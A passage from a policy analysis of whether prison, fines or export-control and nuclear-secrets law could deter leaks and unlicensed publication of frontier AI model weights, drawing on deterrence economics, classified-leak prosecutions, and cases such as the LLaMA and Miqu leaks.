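Damages may not deter a company when the harm it could cause exceeds what it is worth. For example, a company worth $10 billion might expect to gain $300 million from a release that has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can pay at most $10 billion, so its expected damages are only 1% of that, or $100 million. It would go ahead with the release because it expects to gain more than it expects to pay.

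Here too, the state could use a fine instead of prison. Shavell points out that a penalty for a dangerous act requires less wealth than damages for the harm that follows. If the state fined the company $1 billion for the release itself, whether or not a disaster happened, the company could pay and would have no reason to publish. A regulator would need to estimate the chance of disaster in advance, which is hard for a new model. A fine like this would not work for the engineer, because even the expected harm from his leak would far exceed what he owns.

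Damages may also give small companies too little reason to protect someone else's weights, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth. Suppose that a customer worth $50 million runs a developer's model on its own machines, and that a theft would cause $1 billion in harm. Spending $2.2 million on security would reduce the chance of theft from 5% to 1%, preventing $40 million in expected harm. But if the customer is strictly liable, its expected payments fall by only 4% of $50 million, or $2 million, so it will not spend the $2.2 million.

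Under a negligence rule, spending on security could free the company from liability altogether. This would save it 5% of $50 million, or $2.5 million, in expected damages, so it would have a reason to spend. Shavell proves more generally that a negligence rule leads people to take care at lower levels of wealth than strict liability does, assuming courts know what level of care to require.

He also considers making a richer party pay for the harm if it can control the person who causes it. If a developer had to pay when its customer leaked the weights, it would choose its customers more carefully and might refuse to give small ones a copy. The state could also require anyone holding the weights to have a minimum amount of assets, although this would exclude a university laboratory that guarded the weights well but had too little money. Security rules would prevent some thefts directly, to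 the extent that the regulator knew which precautions worked.

### Certainty and severity

Prison can help deter people who cannot pay damages, but it does not deter those who are never caught. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* separates inability to pay from escaping detection, which economists had often treated as one problem. An anonymous leaker with $10 million may be as hard to deter as a poor one.

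At a 10% discount rate, a 10-year sentence and the loss of his savings would cost the engineer about $1.12 million in today's money. A 20-year sentence would bring the total to about $1.48 million. Doubling the sentence would therefore raise the expected penalty by 32%, compared with 100% for doubling the chance of punishment.

Research on ordinary crime supports the same conclusion. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed decades of studies and concluded that a higher chance of arrest deters crime. He found little evidence that lengthening already long sentences deters enough crime to justify the cost. Most of the evidence on the certainty of punishment concerns arrest, so it does not show that imprisoning a larger share of convicted people would also deter crime.

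Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) apply this finding to AI in *Mapping AI Policy*, suggesting that governments may gain more from investing in monitoring and detection than from raising maximum penalties, and that the publicity a case receives may matter more than its effect on the defendant. For weights, detection could mean recording every access to the files and limiting how much data can leave the network. A developer could also give each customer a slightly different copy, so that a leaked file would show which customer it came from. A leaker who expected this could try to alter the file before posting it.

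Studies of street crime may be a poor guide to how engineers behave. In *The Deterrence Effect of Prison* (2017), David Lee and Justin McCrary found that young people in Florida committed only about 2% fewer serious offences when they turned 18, even though they then faced much longer sentences. A 30-year-old with a well-paid career probably thinks further ahead than a teenager. Shavell also warns that places with high crime may respond with harsher punishments, which can make those punishments look ineffective in the statistics.

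He gives several reasons why the first part of a sentence may deter more than the rest. Going to prison at all brings disgrace, the early months may be the most brutal, and prisoners can grow used to prison. A conviction might also end an engineer's career. If the engineer valued that loss at $600,000, the undiscounted sentence needed to deter him at a 50% chance of punishment would fall from 5.3 years to 16 months. But dismissal and a public lawsuit could do much of the same damage, so not all of this deterrence would come from the criminal law.

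### Long sentences for leaking classified documents

People who leak government secrets are the closest comparison. They also have lawful access to files they can copy in minutes, and most could never pay for the harm. The US government has imprisoned several of them for long periods.

Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, gave hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents to WikiLeaks in 2010. In August 2013, a military judge sentenced her to 35 years in prison. President Obama commuted the sentence in 2017, and she left prison after about seven years in custody. Reality Winner, a contractor for the National Security Agency, received five years and three months in 2018 for sending a news site a report on Russian interference in the 2016 election. Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared secret documents with friends on the chat service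 Discord. In November 2024, a judge sentenced him to 15 years.

Leaks continued throughout this period. Edward Snowden gave National Security Agency documents to journalists in 2013, when Manning had spent three years in custody and faced a possible life sentence. He flew to Hong Kong before the first articles appeared and later settled in Russia. Teixeira began sharing documents on Discord in 2022, more than three years after Winner's sentencing. In October 2024, the CIA analyst Asif Rahman leaked documents about Israel's plans to strike Iran, seven months after Teixeira pleaded guilty and accepted a prison term of more than a decade. Rahman received 37 months.

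These cases prove that long sentences do not stop every leak, but such sentences may still deter some people. Roughly four million Americans have security clearances, and very few of them give documents to the press or post them online. Some may hold back because they fear prison, while others are loyal to their colleagues or have never seen anything they wanted to reveal. Nobody can observe how many leaks there would have been with shorter sentences.

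Investigators caught Manning, Winner and Teixeira after each made mistakes that a more careful leaker could avoid. Manning confided in a hacker, who reported her. Winner was one of six people who had printed the report, and she had emailed the news site from her work computer. Teixeira posted to people who knew him, and his superiors had already warned him about his handling of secret material. The government also does not bring charges over most leaks. Agencies referred 120 suspected leaks to the Justice Department in 2017 and 88 in 2018, but prosecutors charged only a handful of people in those years.

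### Leaks of model weights

Meta released its LLaMA language models in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and people began sharing them through BitTorrent. Meta asked websites to take down copies. No one appears to have been sued or criminally charged for the leak. In July 2023, Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

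In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called "Miqu" on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of one of the company's older models and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that helps identify a file. Mensch left a comment on the page suggesting that the user might consider crediting Mistral. He did not demand the copy's removal, and Mistral announced no legal action.

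Neither case tests how well prison deters, because neither seems to have reached court. But they show that an owner may not want a prosecution. Meta was moving towards open releases, and Mistral had already replaced the leaked model with better ones. Prosecutors can bring a case without the owner's consent, but they need its access records and its engineers' testimony. A company might also want to avoid a trial that would expose its poor security.

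Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, is the clearest example of an AI insider whom prosecutors pursued. From 2022, he uploaded more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded. The files described Google's chips and the software for its AI supercomputers, but prosecutors did not accuse him of taking model weights. He copied the text into a notes program and converted it to PDF files so that Google would not detect the transfer. While he was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office to make it look as if he was at work.

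Google discovered Linwei Ding's uploads only in December 2023, and the FBI arrested him the following March. In January 2026, a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Each espionage count carried up to 15 years in prison, so he already risked a very long sentence when he began copying. He hid the copying because of that risk, but he did not stop. The conviction may do more to deter other engineers, because it shows that a prosecution over AI secrets can succeed.

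No leak or theft of a leading American laboratory's closed weights appears to have become public in 2025 or 2026. Effective security would explain that, but so would thefts that went unnoticed or that companies kept quiet. An intelligence service that obtained the weights would have strong reasons to keep them secret.

A leaker goes to prison only if he is identified, arrested, charged and convicted. Suppose the chances of these steps are 60%, 90%, 60% and 90%, each assuming the previous step has happened. Although each step is more likely than not, the chance of all four is only about 29%, which is roughly the level below which no sentence would deter the engineer who discounts at 10%.

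### Why people leak

The engineer's calculation is simple because he wants money. Other people leak because they believe in a cause, want to impress their friends or work for a foreign government. The table shows which of them a penalty is likely to deter.

| Motive | Damages or a fine | Prison |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Deters if the leaker has more to lose than to gain, or if a court can take the payment | Deters if he thinks punishment is likely |
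| Ideology | Rarely deters | Deters some people, but not those prepared to go to prison |
| Status | Often deters if he thinks someone will identify him | Deters on the same condition, and a short sentence may be enough |
| Service to a foreign state | Rarely deters, because the state can repay him | May deter an insider in the United States, but not officers abroad |

People who act from conviction can value their cause at more than any buyer would pay. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. He expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth, although OpenAI later said it would not take them. Criticizing an employer is lawful and very different from leaking its weights. But if the engineer in the example valued a release at $1.7 million, it would be worth as much to him as he would lose by giving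 up his savings and serving a life sentence. No sentence would then deter him unless punishment was certain.

Some idealists would still fear prison. An employee might believe that AI should belong to everyone but also have two small children, and a realistic prospect of five years away from them could be enough to prevent a leak. Prison could therefore reduce ideological leaks without stopping the most determined people, who might even welcome a trial as a chance to make their case in public.

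Status is a weaker motive, at least in money terms. Suppose someone values the admiration of an online group at $20,000 and has $200,000 in savings. If a court could take all his savings, any chance of punishment above 10% would deter him. At a 5% chance, deterring him would take a further $200,000 loss, or 16 months in prison. But people like Teixeira may not make this calculation. He shared documents with a small group and may not have expected them to spread further. A clear warning each time someone opens the weights, with a reminder that the system records access, might deter such people more than a longer sentence would.

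A foreign intelligence service can pay an insider's fines, support his family and help him leave the country, but prison remains a serious threat to him while he is in the United States. It is a much smaller threat to officers abroad, although they can be caught too. American agents lured the Chinese intelligence officer Xu Yanjun to Belgium, where police arrested him in 2018. A US judge later sentenced him to 20 years in prison for trying to steal aviation secrets, but he returned to China in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

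### Side effects of heavy sentences

A longer sentence gives a leaker more reason to hide his identity. Shavell mentions research showing that offenders may respond to heavier penalties by spending more to avoid punishment. In the engineer's case, raising the sentence from eight years to 20 increases his possible loss from $1 million to about $1.48 million. But if the longer sentence makes him careful enough to reduce the chance of punishment from 50% to 30%, the expected penalty falls from $500,000 to $443,000, and the harsher law deters him less.

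Heavy sentences can also discourage a leaker from limiting the damage. An employee who sends weights to three friends and regrets it an hour later could still tell his employer and ask his friends to delete the file. If he already faces the maximum sentence, he has little reason to confess. A statute could reserve the longest sentences for public releases and offer a large reduction to leakers who made a full report before the file had spread. Without those conditions on the reduction, people might leak first and confess once it was too late.

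A new crime of leaking weights could also add to the fears of employees who want to warn the public. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. Even if the new crime did not apply to such employees, an agent looking for a leaker might seize their phones and read their messages.

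A whistleblower seldom needs to release the weights. Test results and internal emails are usually better evidence that a company has hidden a danger, and are much easier for a journalist or an official to understand. Congress could state that the offence covers only the weights, not documents about them. If an independent expert had to test the model, a government laboratory could run it without making a copy public. These protections would keep the threat of prison for anyone who posts the model, but they would do little to reassure an employee who doubted that prosecutors would respect them.

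### What a prevented leak is worth

Preventing a leak may only delay a criminal's access to a capability until he can download an open model of similar ability. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months.

Suppose a leaked frontier model would cause an extra $500 million in expected harm each month until an open model caught up with it. If catching up took four months, a leak at release would cause $2 billion in extra harm. A criminal offence that reduced the yearly chance of such a leak from 5% to 4% would then have an expected benefit of $20 million a year. If catching up took two years, the benefit would be $120 million a year. Congress would have to compare this benefit with the cost of prosecutions and the loss of any lawful research that the offence discouraged.

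A four-month lead may still be valuable. A software company could use the time to find and repair flaws that a new model can exploit, but developing and distributing a vaccine against a biological threat can take much longer. The average may also hide larger gaps in particular skills. A closed model a year ahead in designing cyberattacks would be worth protecting even if open models were close behind it in writing essays. A thief could also take a model months before its release, when its lead over open models would be greater.

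If a Chinese company has already published an equally capable model, punishing an American company for publishing its own model without a license does little to keep the capability from criminals. The benefit of punishment depends on how far the American model is ahead of the best foreign open model. It could be large if an American laboratory published its most advanced model, and close to zero if the model was no more capable than foreign open ones.

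An American offence would have little direct effect on the foreign publishers. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, and France does not extradite its own citizens to the United States. Extradition can take years even from a cooperative country. British police arrested Julian Assange, the Australian founder of WikiLeaks, in April 2019, and the United States sought his extradition for obtaining and publishing secret documents. He fought the request from a London prison for five years, then pleaded guilty to one charge in exchange for his release. His long detention was itself a punishment, but it depended on Britain's willingness to hold him.

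For people whom courts cannot reach, Curl and Rozenshtein suggest targeting the supply of chips and rented computing power, which a small number of companies control. TIME reports that the Gladstone plan takes a similar view, that regulating the spread of advanced chips might be the most important long-term safeguard. Chip controls could slow a foreign laboratory that wanted to train and publish a frontier model, and they could make a stolen model harder to run at scale. They would not stop someone from copying a file, and the better algorithms that erode compute thresholds could eventually make chip controls impractical too.

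## Whether nuclear-secrets and export-control crimes are good models

Americans can already go to prison under the Atomic Energy Act for disclosing nuclear-weapons data, and under export-control law for sending sensitive technology abroad without a licence. A law against releasing model weights, such as the publication ban that the Gladstone plan asked officials to consider, could borrow from either. Nuclear-weapons data remains legally secret even after someone publishes it, whereas most export controls on information stop applying once the information is published.

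### Restricted Data

Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, and an official can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. Nuclear secrets need no such decision. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Restricted Data means all data about any of three subjects, unless the government has declassified it:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
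- the production of "special nuclear material", chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium;
- the use of that material to produce energy.

Information can be Restricted Data no matter who discovered it or whether any official has seen it. Lawyers call such data "born secret", although the phrase is not in the Atomic Energy Act. Suppose a physicist works out a new way to trigger a hydrogen bomb using only textbooks. On the government's reading, her notes are Restricted Data as soon as she writes them, even if she has never held a security clearance or worked for the government. Keeping the notes is not in itself a crime, but giving them to someone else could be.

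Congress adopted this approach in 1946, when the United States was the only country with the bomb and nearly all American nuclear research took place in government projects. A rule that covered everything therefore affected few private people. In 1954, Congress allowed companies to build reactors, and the government declassified much of the data they needed. The Act requires officials to keep reviewing Restricted Data and release whatever no longer poses an undue risk.

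Officials have rarely applied the rule to private discoveries. In the best-known example, the Energy Department decided in 2001 that parts of a laser method for enriching uranium were Restricted Data. The Australian company Silex Systems had developed the method with private money. It wanted to sell the technology in the United States and did not challenge the decision in court.

The Atomic Energy Act could conceivably apply to a language model that has learned nuclear weapons data, because its disclosure offences cover information "involving or incorporating" Restricted Data. No court has considered whether a file of model weights can incorporate Restricted Data. Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration since 2024 to test whether its models can reveal such data. The Act does not cover biological weapons or cyberattacks, so a general penalty for releasing dangerous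 weights would need a new statute.

### Penalties by intent and role

*The Public Health and Welfare*, Title 42 of the U.S. Code, sets out the nuclear-secrets offences. The longest sentences are for people who intend to harm the United States or help another country.

| Offence | Who can commit it | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing Restricted Data (§ 2274(a)) | Anyone who has it, lawfully or not | Intent to injure the United States or secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Life in prison and $100,000 |
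| Disclosing Restricted Data (§ 2274(b)) | Anyone who has it, lawfully or not | Reason to believe that someone will use it for either of those ends | 10 years and $50,000 |
| Acquiring Restricted Data (§ 2275) | Anyone | Intent to injure the United States or secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Life in prison and $100,000 |
| Altering, hiding or destroying certain records that contain it (§ 2276) | Anyone | Intent to injure the United States or secure an advantage to a foreign nation | Life in prison and $20,000 |
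| Disclosing it to an unauthorized person (§ 2277) | Current and former federal employees, service members, contractors, licensees and their staff, and anyone who conspires with them | Knowing disclosure, with at least reason to believe that the data is restricted and the recipient unauthorized | $12,500, no prison |

A general sentencing law lets judges impose fines of up to $250,000 on individuals for most federal felonies, including those in the table. The U.S. Code gives prosecutors ten years to bring charges under sections 2274 to 2276, compared with five for most federal crimes.

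Under the insider offence in section 2277, a laboratory employee who knowingly shows a restricted drawing to a friend, with no reason to expect that it will help a foreign country, faces only a fine. But prosecutors can often add a charge under the Espionage Act, which protects national defence information more generally and carries up to ten years in prison.

Intent can be hard to prove, even when the defendant is an insider. In December 1999, a grand jury indicted Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, for copying nuclear-weapons simulation programs onto portable tapes. Many of the 59 charges carried possible life sentences. Prosecutors could not show that he had meant to help another country, and in September 2000 he pleaded guilty to a single charge of mishandling defence information. The judge released him after nine months in jail, most of it in solitary confinement,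 and apologized for how the government had treated him. Jonathan Toebbe, a Navy engineer, was easier to convict because he had offered submarine-reactor data to a foreign government and delivered some of it to an FBI agent posing as its representative. In 2022, a judge sentenced him to more than 19 years in prison.

A weights offence that used the wording of section 2274(b) would fill a gap in trade-secret law. Prosecutors would have to show that the person who released the weights had reason to believe a foreign country would use the model to its advantage. Anyone who puts a frontier model on the internet has reason to believe this, so prosecutors could convict an engineer who did it on principle.

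However, so does anyone who publishes a harmless but useful model. A Canadian hospital that downloads a better transcription program gains an advantage, and the Supreme Court held in *Gorin v. United States* (1941) that similar words in the Espionage Act cover an advantage to any foreign nation, friendly or not. Nuclear law avoids this problem because it covers only a few dangerous subjects. If a weights offence used the same words, the definition of a covered model would have to provide nearly all the protection for harmless releases.

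### *United States v. The Progressive*

The government's best-known attempt to enforce born secrecy against a private person began in early 1979. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and relied on published material, interviews and tours of weapons factories. He wanted to show that secrecy was keeping the public out of decisions about nuclear weapons.

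The Energy Department obtained a draft and concluded that about a fifth of it was Restricted Data. It offered to help rewrite those passages, but the editors refused. The government then sued under a provision of the Atomic Energy Act that allows an injunction against an expected violation. Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order on March 9 and a preliminary injunction on March 26. He held that publishing an article could count as "communicating" Restricted Data under section 2274(b). He thought the article might help a medium-sized country develop a bomb faster, though it would not teach a reader to build one at home.

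In May, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found reports containing information similar to that in Morland's article on the public shelves of the Los Alamos library, where officials had put them by mistake. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, then wrote his own account of the design in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection* printed it on September 16. The government dropped its case the next day and never charged anyone. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

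An appeals court heard arguments three days before Hansen's letter appeared, but it never ruled because the government dropped the case. The only ruling on born secrecy for a private person's own work is therefore a preliminary one by a single trial judge. No higher court has decided whether Congress can make such work secret from the start, and the law of prior restraint would complicate any new attempt.

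An order against releasing weights might last longer than Judge Warren's. Hansen worked out much the same idea as Morland and fit it into a letter, but no hobbyist could reconstruct a frontier model's weights from interviews and encyclopedias. If only one company had the file, an injunction against that company and its employees could keep it secret for months. Once somebody uploaded it, however, anyone who downloaded it could run the model on suitable chips the same day, whereas readers of Morland's article would still have needed plutonium and a factory to build a bomb.

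### Export-control penalties

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Anyone who wilfully violates the controls can receive up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. If the violation was not wilful, the department can still seek a civil penalty of $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation (about $374,000 in 2025), or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. It can also revoke a company's licences or bar it from exporting.

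Prosecutors must generally prove that the person knew the conduct was unlawful, as in Roth's case, but most civil violations require no such knowledge. An employer can be fined because a clerk selected the wrong country code, even though the clerk's mistake was not a crime.

Cases usually begin with Commerce Department investigators. Under the department's published guidelines, they should consider whether the exporter acted deliberately or recklessly, whether managers knew, how sensitive the item was, and whether the company had a serious compliance programme. They can close the case, send a warning letter, propose a fine or refer the matter to the Justice Department, where prosecutors decide whether to bring charges. If a company reports its own violation, the starting figure for its civil penalty is normally half the usual amount. Under a Justice Department policy, it can also generally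 avoid prosecution if it cooperates and corrects the problem, unless the conduct was especially serious.

Two cases show the difference between civil and criminal enforcement of export controls. In April 2023, the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling more than $1 billion of drives to the Chinese company Huawei without licences. Seagate had argued that the rules did not cover its drives, and it faced only civil penalties. In July 2025, the software company Cadence agreed to plead guilty to selling chip-design tools to a Chinese military university through a front company. Some of its employees had known who the real customer was. Cadence agreed to pay about $140 million in criminal and civil penalties.

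This structure would suit weights in some ways. An engineer who finds that her company gave a foreign contractor access to the wrong folder could report the mistake with a good chance that no one would go to prison. A manager who renamed the folder to get it past the company's security team would be unlikely to get the same treatment. But the civil penalty formula would work badly for a leak. A free upload has no transaction value, so the limit might be a few hundred thousand dollars for a model that cost $100 million to train. A statute could use the training cost instead, as California's SB 1047 would have done.

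### Published information and fundamental research

The Commerce Department's export rules generally do not cover published information, which includes anything on a website that the public can read or download without restrictions on sharing it further. An engineer who emails a controlled technical file to one researcher in Beijing may commit a crime, even though her employer can usually post the same file publicly without a licence.

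This makes some sense for ordinary technology. A company with a valuable manufacturing process has little reason to give it away, and requiring a licence to send one person a document that anyone can read would serve no purpose. Weights are different because some developers publish them as a business strategy, and the publication itself may create the danger.

A separate exclusion covers fundamental research, meaning work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and for which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions. President Reagan endorsed this approach in a 1985 directive, which said the government should classify research when national security required control and otherwise leave it unrestricted. A university team that trained a model and intended to publish it could probably rely on the exclusion. The exclusion would not cover closed weights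 that an academic borrowed from a company under a confidentiality agreement, even if he planned to publish his own paper.

How export-control law would treat a leaker is less certain. He could argue that uploading controlled weights made them published information, which the rules do not cover. A prosecutor would reply that the owner's restrictions still applied and that a person cannot escape a licence requirement by violating it on a large scale. A weights statute should settle the question explicitly.

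The department has made exceptions to the exclusion before. People who publish some kinds of encryption code must notify the government. Since 2020, anyone posting certain gun-making files has needed a licence if the files are ready to load into a 3D printer or similar machine. An ordinary article about how guns work does not need one. Weights resemble a printer file because a machine can use them directly, so the gun-file rule gives legislators a precedent for controlling publication. The precedent is much narrower than they would need, because a printer file for a gun part makes only that part and a frontier model can do thousands of things.

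### The 2025 diffusion rule

In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first general export control on model weights as part of its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which also imposed worldwide licensing for advanced AI chips. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the rule exempted all open-weight models and closed models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. It applied to closed weights produced abroad on chips made with American technology, so a developer could not avoid the control by training in a foreign data centre. Some companies from close allies could use an exception.

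A person who wilfully sent covered weights abroad without a licence would have risked the ordinary 20-year maximum. Many thefts and leaks would therefore have carried a serious penalty, and prosecutors would not have had to prove that anyone intended to profit. But a company could have avoided the rule entirely by publishing its weights. Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* describes weights that are freely available to the public as outside the control, which is consistent with the general exclusion for published information.

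The rule was never tested in practice, because two days before companies had to start complying on May 15, 2025, the department told its officials not to enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a new rule, in force since November 19, 2026, formally removed the classification for weights. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the new rule removed the provision on weights produced abroad. The replacement rule focuses on chips and on data centres that rent computing power to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes.

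The department can still require a licence for a particular model by letter, as it did with Anthropic in June. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* says that the letter reportedly relied on the Export Control Reform Act and controls on military-intelligence users, and that nothing about it appeared in the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules. Such a letter gives clear warning only to the company that receives it, so a contractor who had never heard of it could hardly violate it wilfully.

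### Chokepoints other than publication

By September, some lawyers had begun looking for better places to apply export controls. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Just Security argues that controls on open models would probably be porous, and favors basing each model's release on its risks.

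Chips are an obvious target for export controls. The November rule requires a licence for advanced chips that the exporter knows will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies from the listed countries. One Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. If each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, 760 would take about ten years to reach 10^26 operations. The limit would therefore hinder anyone trying to train a frontier model in a single rented data centre. But a server with eight H100s uses only about 1% of the limit, so a small group could still run many large open models.

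Other proposals would restrict the models themselves. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. It would have banned importing AI technology developed in China and exporting American AI technology there. Violators would have faced penalties from export-control law, including up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also have barred Americans from joint AI research with many Chinese institutions. Hawley introduced it after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful open model, and critics pointed out that an American who downloaded the model might be importing Chinese technology. The Senate did not vote on the bill.

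Hawley's bill mainly concerned where a model came from or went, rather than how dangerous it was. A student who downloaded a weak Chinese translation model could have faced prison, while someone who leaked dangerous American weights to a criminal in Brazil might not have broken the bill's rules. Whether an American developer could publish its own weights would have depended largely on the definition of an export. An open release would have been lawful if the usual exclusion for published information still applied. Otherwise, the bill might have banned nearly all open releases, because people in China can download anything on a public website.

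Officials considered restrictions on Chinese open models again in the summer of 2026. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how a ban would apply to an American company running a Chinese model on its own servers, or to a start-up's improved version of one. The think tank wants regulators and prosecutors to focus on "conduct, not code". In a survey by the start-up investor Y Combinator, nearly half the founders said they used open-weight models in their products. A broad criminal ban could therefore have threatened many people who meant no harm.

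In October 2026, China's government proposed export controls on the technologies behind AI models that meet certain technical thresholds. The criteria include 10^26 operations, two trillion parameters and a place among the world's ten highest-ranked models, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. The draft would not restrict ordinary access through websites and programming interfaces. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that developers had to register covered exports immediately, including when they license technology abroad, but that what counts as an export is less clear for a model than for a piece of metal. If officials decided that a public download was an export, China would control open releases that the American diffusion rule did not restrict.

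### How weights compare with nuclear data and controlled exports

| | Nuclear-weapons data | Export-controlled technology | Frontier model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who usually creates it | Government laboratories and their contractors | Companies | Companies |
| How narrow the category is | A few subjects fixed by statute | A long list that officials can amend | Depends on the threshold or test that legislators choose |
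| Civilian uses | Few for weapon designs, many for reactor data | Many | Many, in the same file as the dangerous abilities |
| Independent rediscovery | Usually takes years, and a design is useless without rare materials | Varies widely | Rivals can match a model's abilities within months if they have enough chips |
| Whether publication ends control | Not legally, but largely in practice | Usually, both legally and in practice | Largely in practice |
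| Whether likely offenders hold clearances | Usually | Usually not | Usually not |

The government could keep nuclear secrets partly because it employed, or paid the employers of, almost everyone who knew them. Before a weapons designer receives a clearance to see secret documents, investigators look into his finances and foreign contacts. He signs an agreement, receives training and works with documents marked as classified. If he then discloses a secret, he can hardly claim that he did not know the rules. An AI engineer may have signed only an ordinary employment contract, and the students and hobbyists who alter models have usually signed nothing. A criminal law for weights would have to provide the warning that the clearance process gives, or else punish people who were never warned.

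Congress could bring the laboratories closer to the nuclear system by requiring background checks for everyone with access to the most dangerous weights. But if clearance required citizenship, as it generally does for government secrets, many of the people who build these models could not work on them. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026), Graylin and Rosenwasser note that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born.

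The nuclear analogy is weakest when it comes to civilian use. A detailed warhead design has one main purpose, so the public loses little when it stays secret. A model that helps a criminal plan a cyberattack may also help a hospital repair its network. The Energy Department thought it could remove the dangerous fifth of Morland's article and leave the rest, but nobody knows how to cleanly remove one ability from a set of weights. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that a closed commercial model that hundreds of millions of people depend on, unlike enriched uranium, cannot be locked away "with no consequences".

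Secrecy is also worth less when rivals can soon make the same discovery. Nuclear history offers mixed evidence on how much time secrecy gains. Leo Szilard and other physicists began withholding their findings from journals before the United States entered the Second World War. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) quotes a history of American classification in which the Germans, who had not seen the withheld measurements, wrongly rejected graphite for their reactors and never obtained enough of the alternative. In the 1960s, however, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from public sources, and they produced a credible design in about three years. For a real government or terrorist group, the hard part would have been obtaining the plutonium.

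AI developers catch up with rivals faster than the Soviet Union caught up with the United States in testing an atomic bomb, which took four years even with the help of spies. In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged that the open Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, according to National Law Review. In July the center found another open Chinese model, GLM-5.2, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. Developers do not need to reproduce a rival's exact weights, because different weights with the same abilities are just as useful. Keeping one company's weights secret can therefore delay the spread of an ability, but seldom for as long as four years.

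Mark and Scher, who support restrictions on dangerous AI, apply the nuclear precedent mainly to research. They compare chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science. Their proposal would let agencies classify sensitive research methods, while the release of finished models would fall under a separate licensing system, more like the approval of aircraft or drugs. The division makes sense because a short description of a better training method could help every laboratory in the world, while a set of weights provides one model. However, methods are easier to rediscover than weights, and the researchers who most need to share them often work at universities.

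### What a weights statute could borrow

Grading penalties by intent would also work well for model weights. Someone who steals weights for a foreign intelligence service could face the longest sentence, and an employee who knowingly posts a covered secret model without wanting to help any government could face a shorter one. Life imprisonment would be hard to justify for most models. "Reason to believe" is too weak a standard for a category as broad as weights, and requiring wilfulness would protect researchers better.

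The separate civil and criminal tracks of export law would also be useful. Officials could fine a company that lost weights through poor security or published a model because it misunderstood a threshold, while prosecutors concentrated on people who ignored a warning or hid their actions. Published guidelines could explain how officials choose between the tracks.

Born secrecy would fit weights badly. A model may acquire a dangerous ability halfway through training, before anyone has tested it, and its developers may be sharing copies with contractors at the time. If the weights became secret automatically at that point, the engineers could commit an offence without being able to know it. They would know when the restriction applied if it began with a written notice or an entry on a public list. The Atomic Energy Act's continuous review of what should stay secret is a better idea to copy,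 since an exceptional model may become ordinary within a year.

Neither body of law offers a tested precedent for imprisoning an owner for publishing its own weights. The injunction against *The Progressive* ended before an appeals court could rule on it, and export law usually doesn't cover published information. Congress would have to write an exception to that rule, like the one for gun files, and state whether the control continued after the upload. If the control ended immediately, a leaker might escape punishment by making the release as wide as possible, but if it never ended, someone could go to prison years later for reposting a file that thousands of people already had. Congress could keep the original releaser liable but end liability for everyone else once the government had removed the model from its list.

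## Whether free-speech law allows prison for publishing weights

No court has decided whether the First Amendment, which bars Congress from "abridging the freedom of speech", protects the publication of model weights. Judges have often let the government restrict other kinds of computer files because of what a computer does with them. Those rulings would help Congress defend a narrow criminal offence. A requirement to get permission before publishing, or an offence that required no proof of fault, would be easier to challenge.

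### Whether weights are speech

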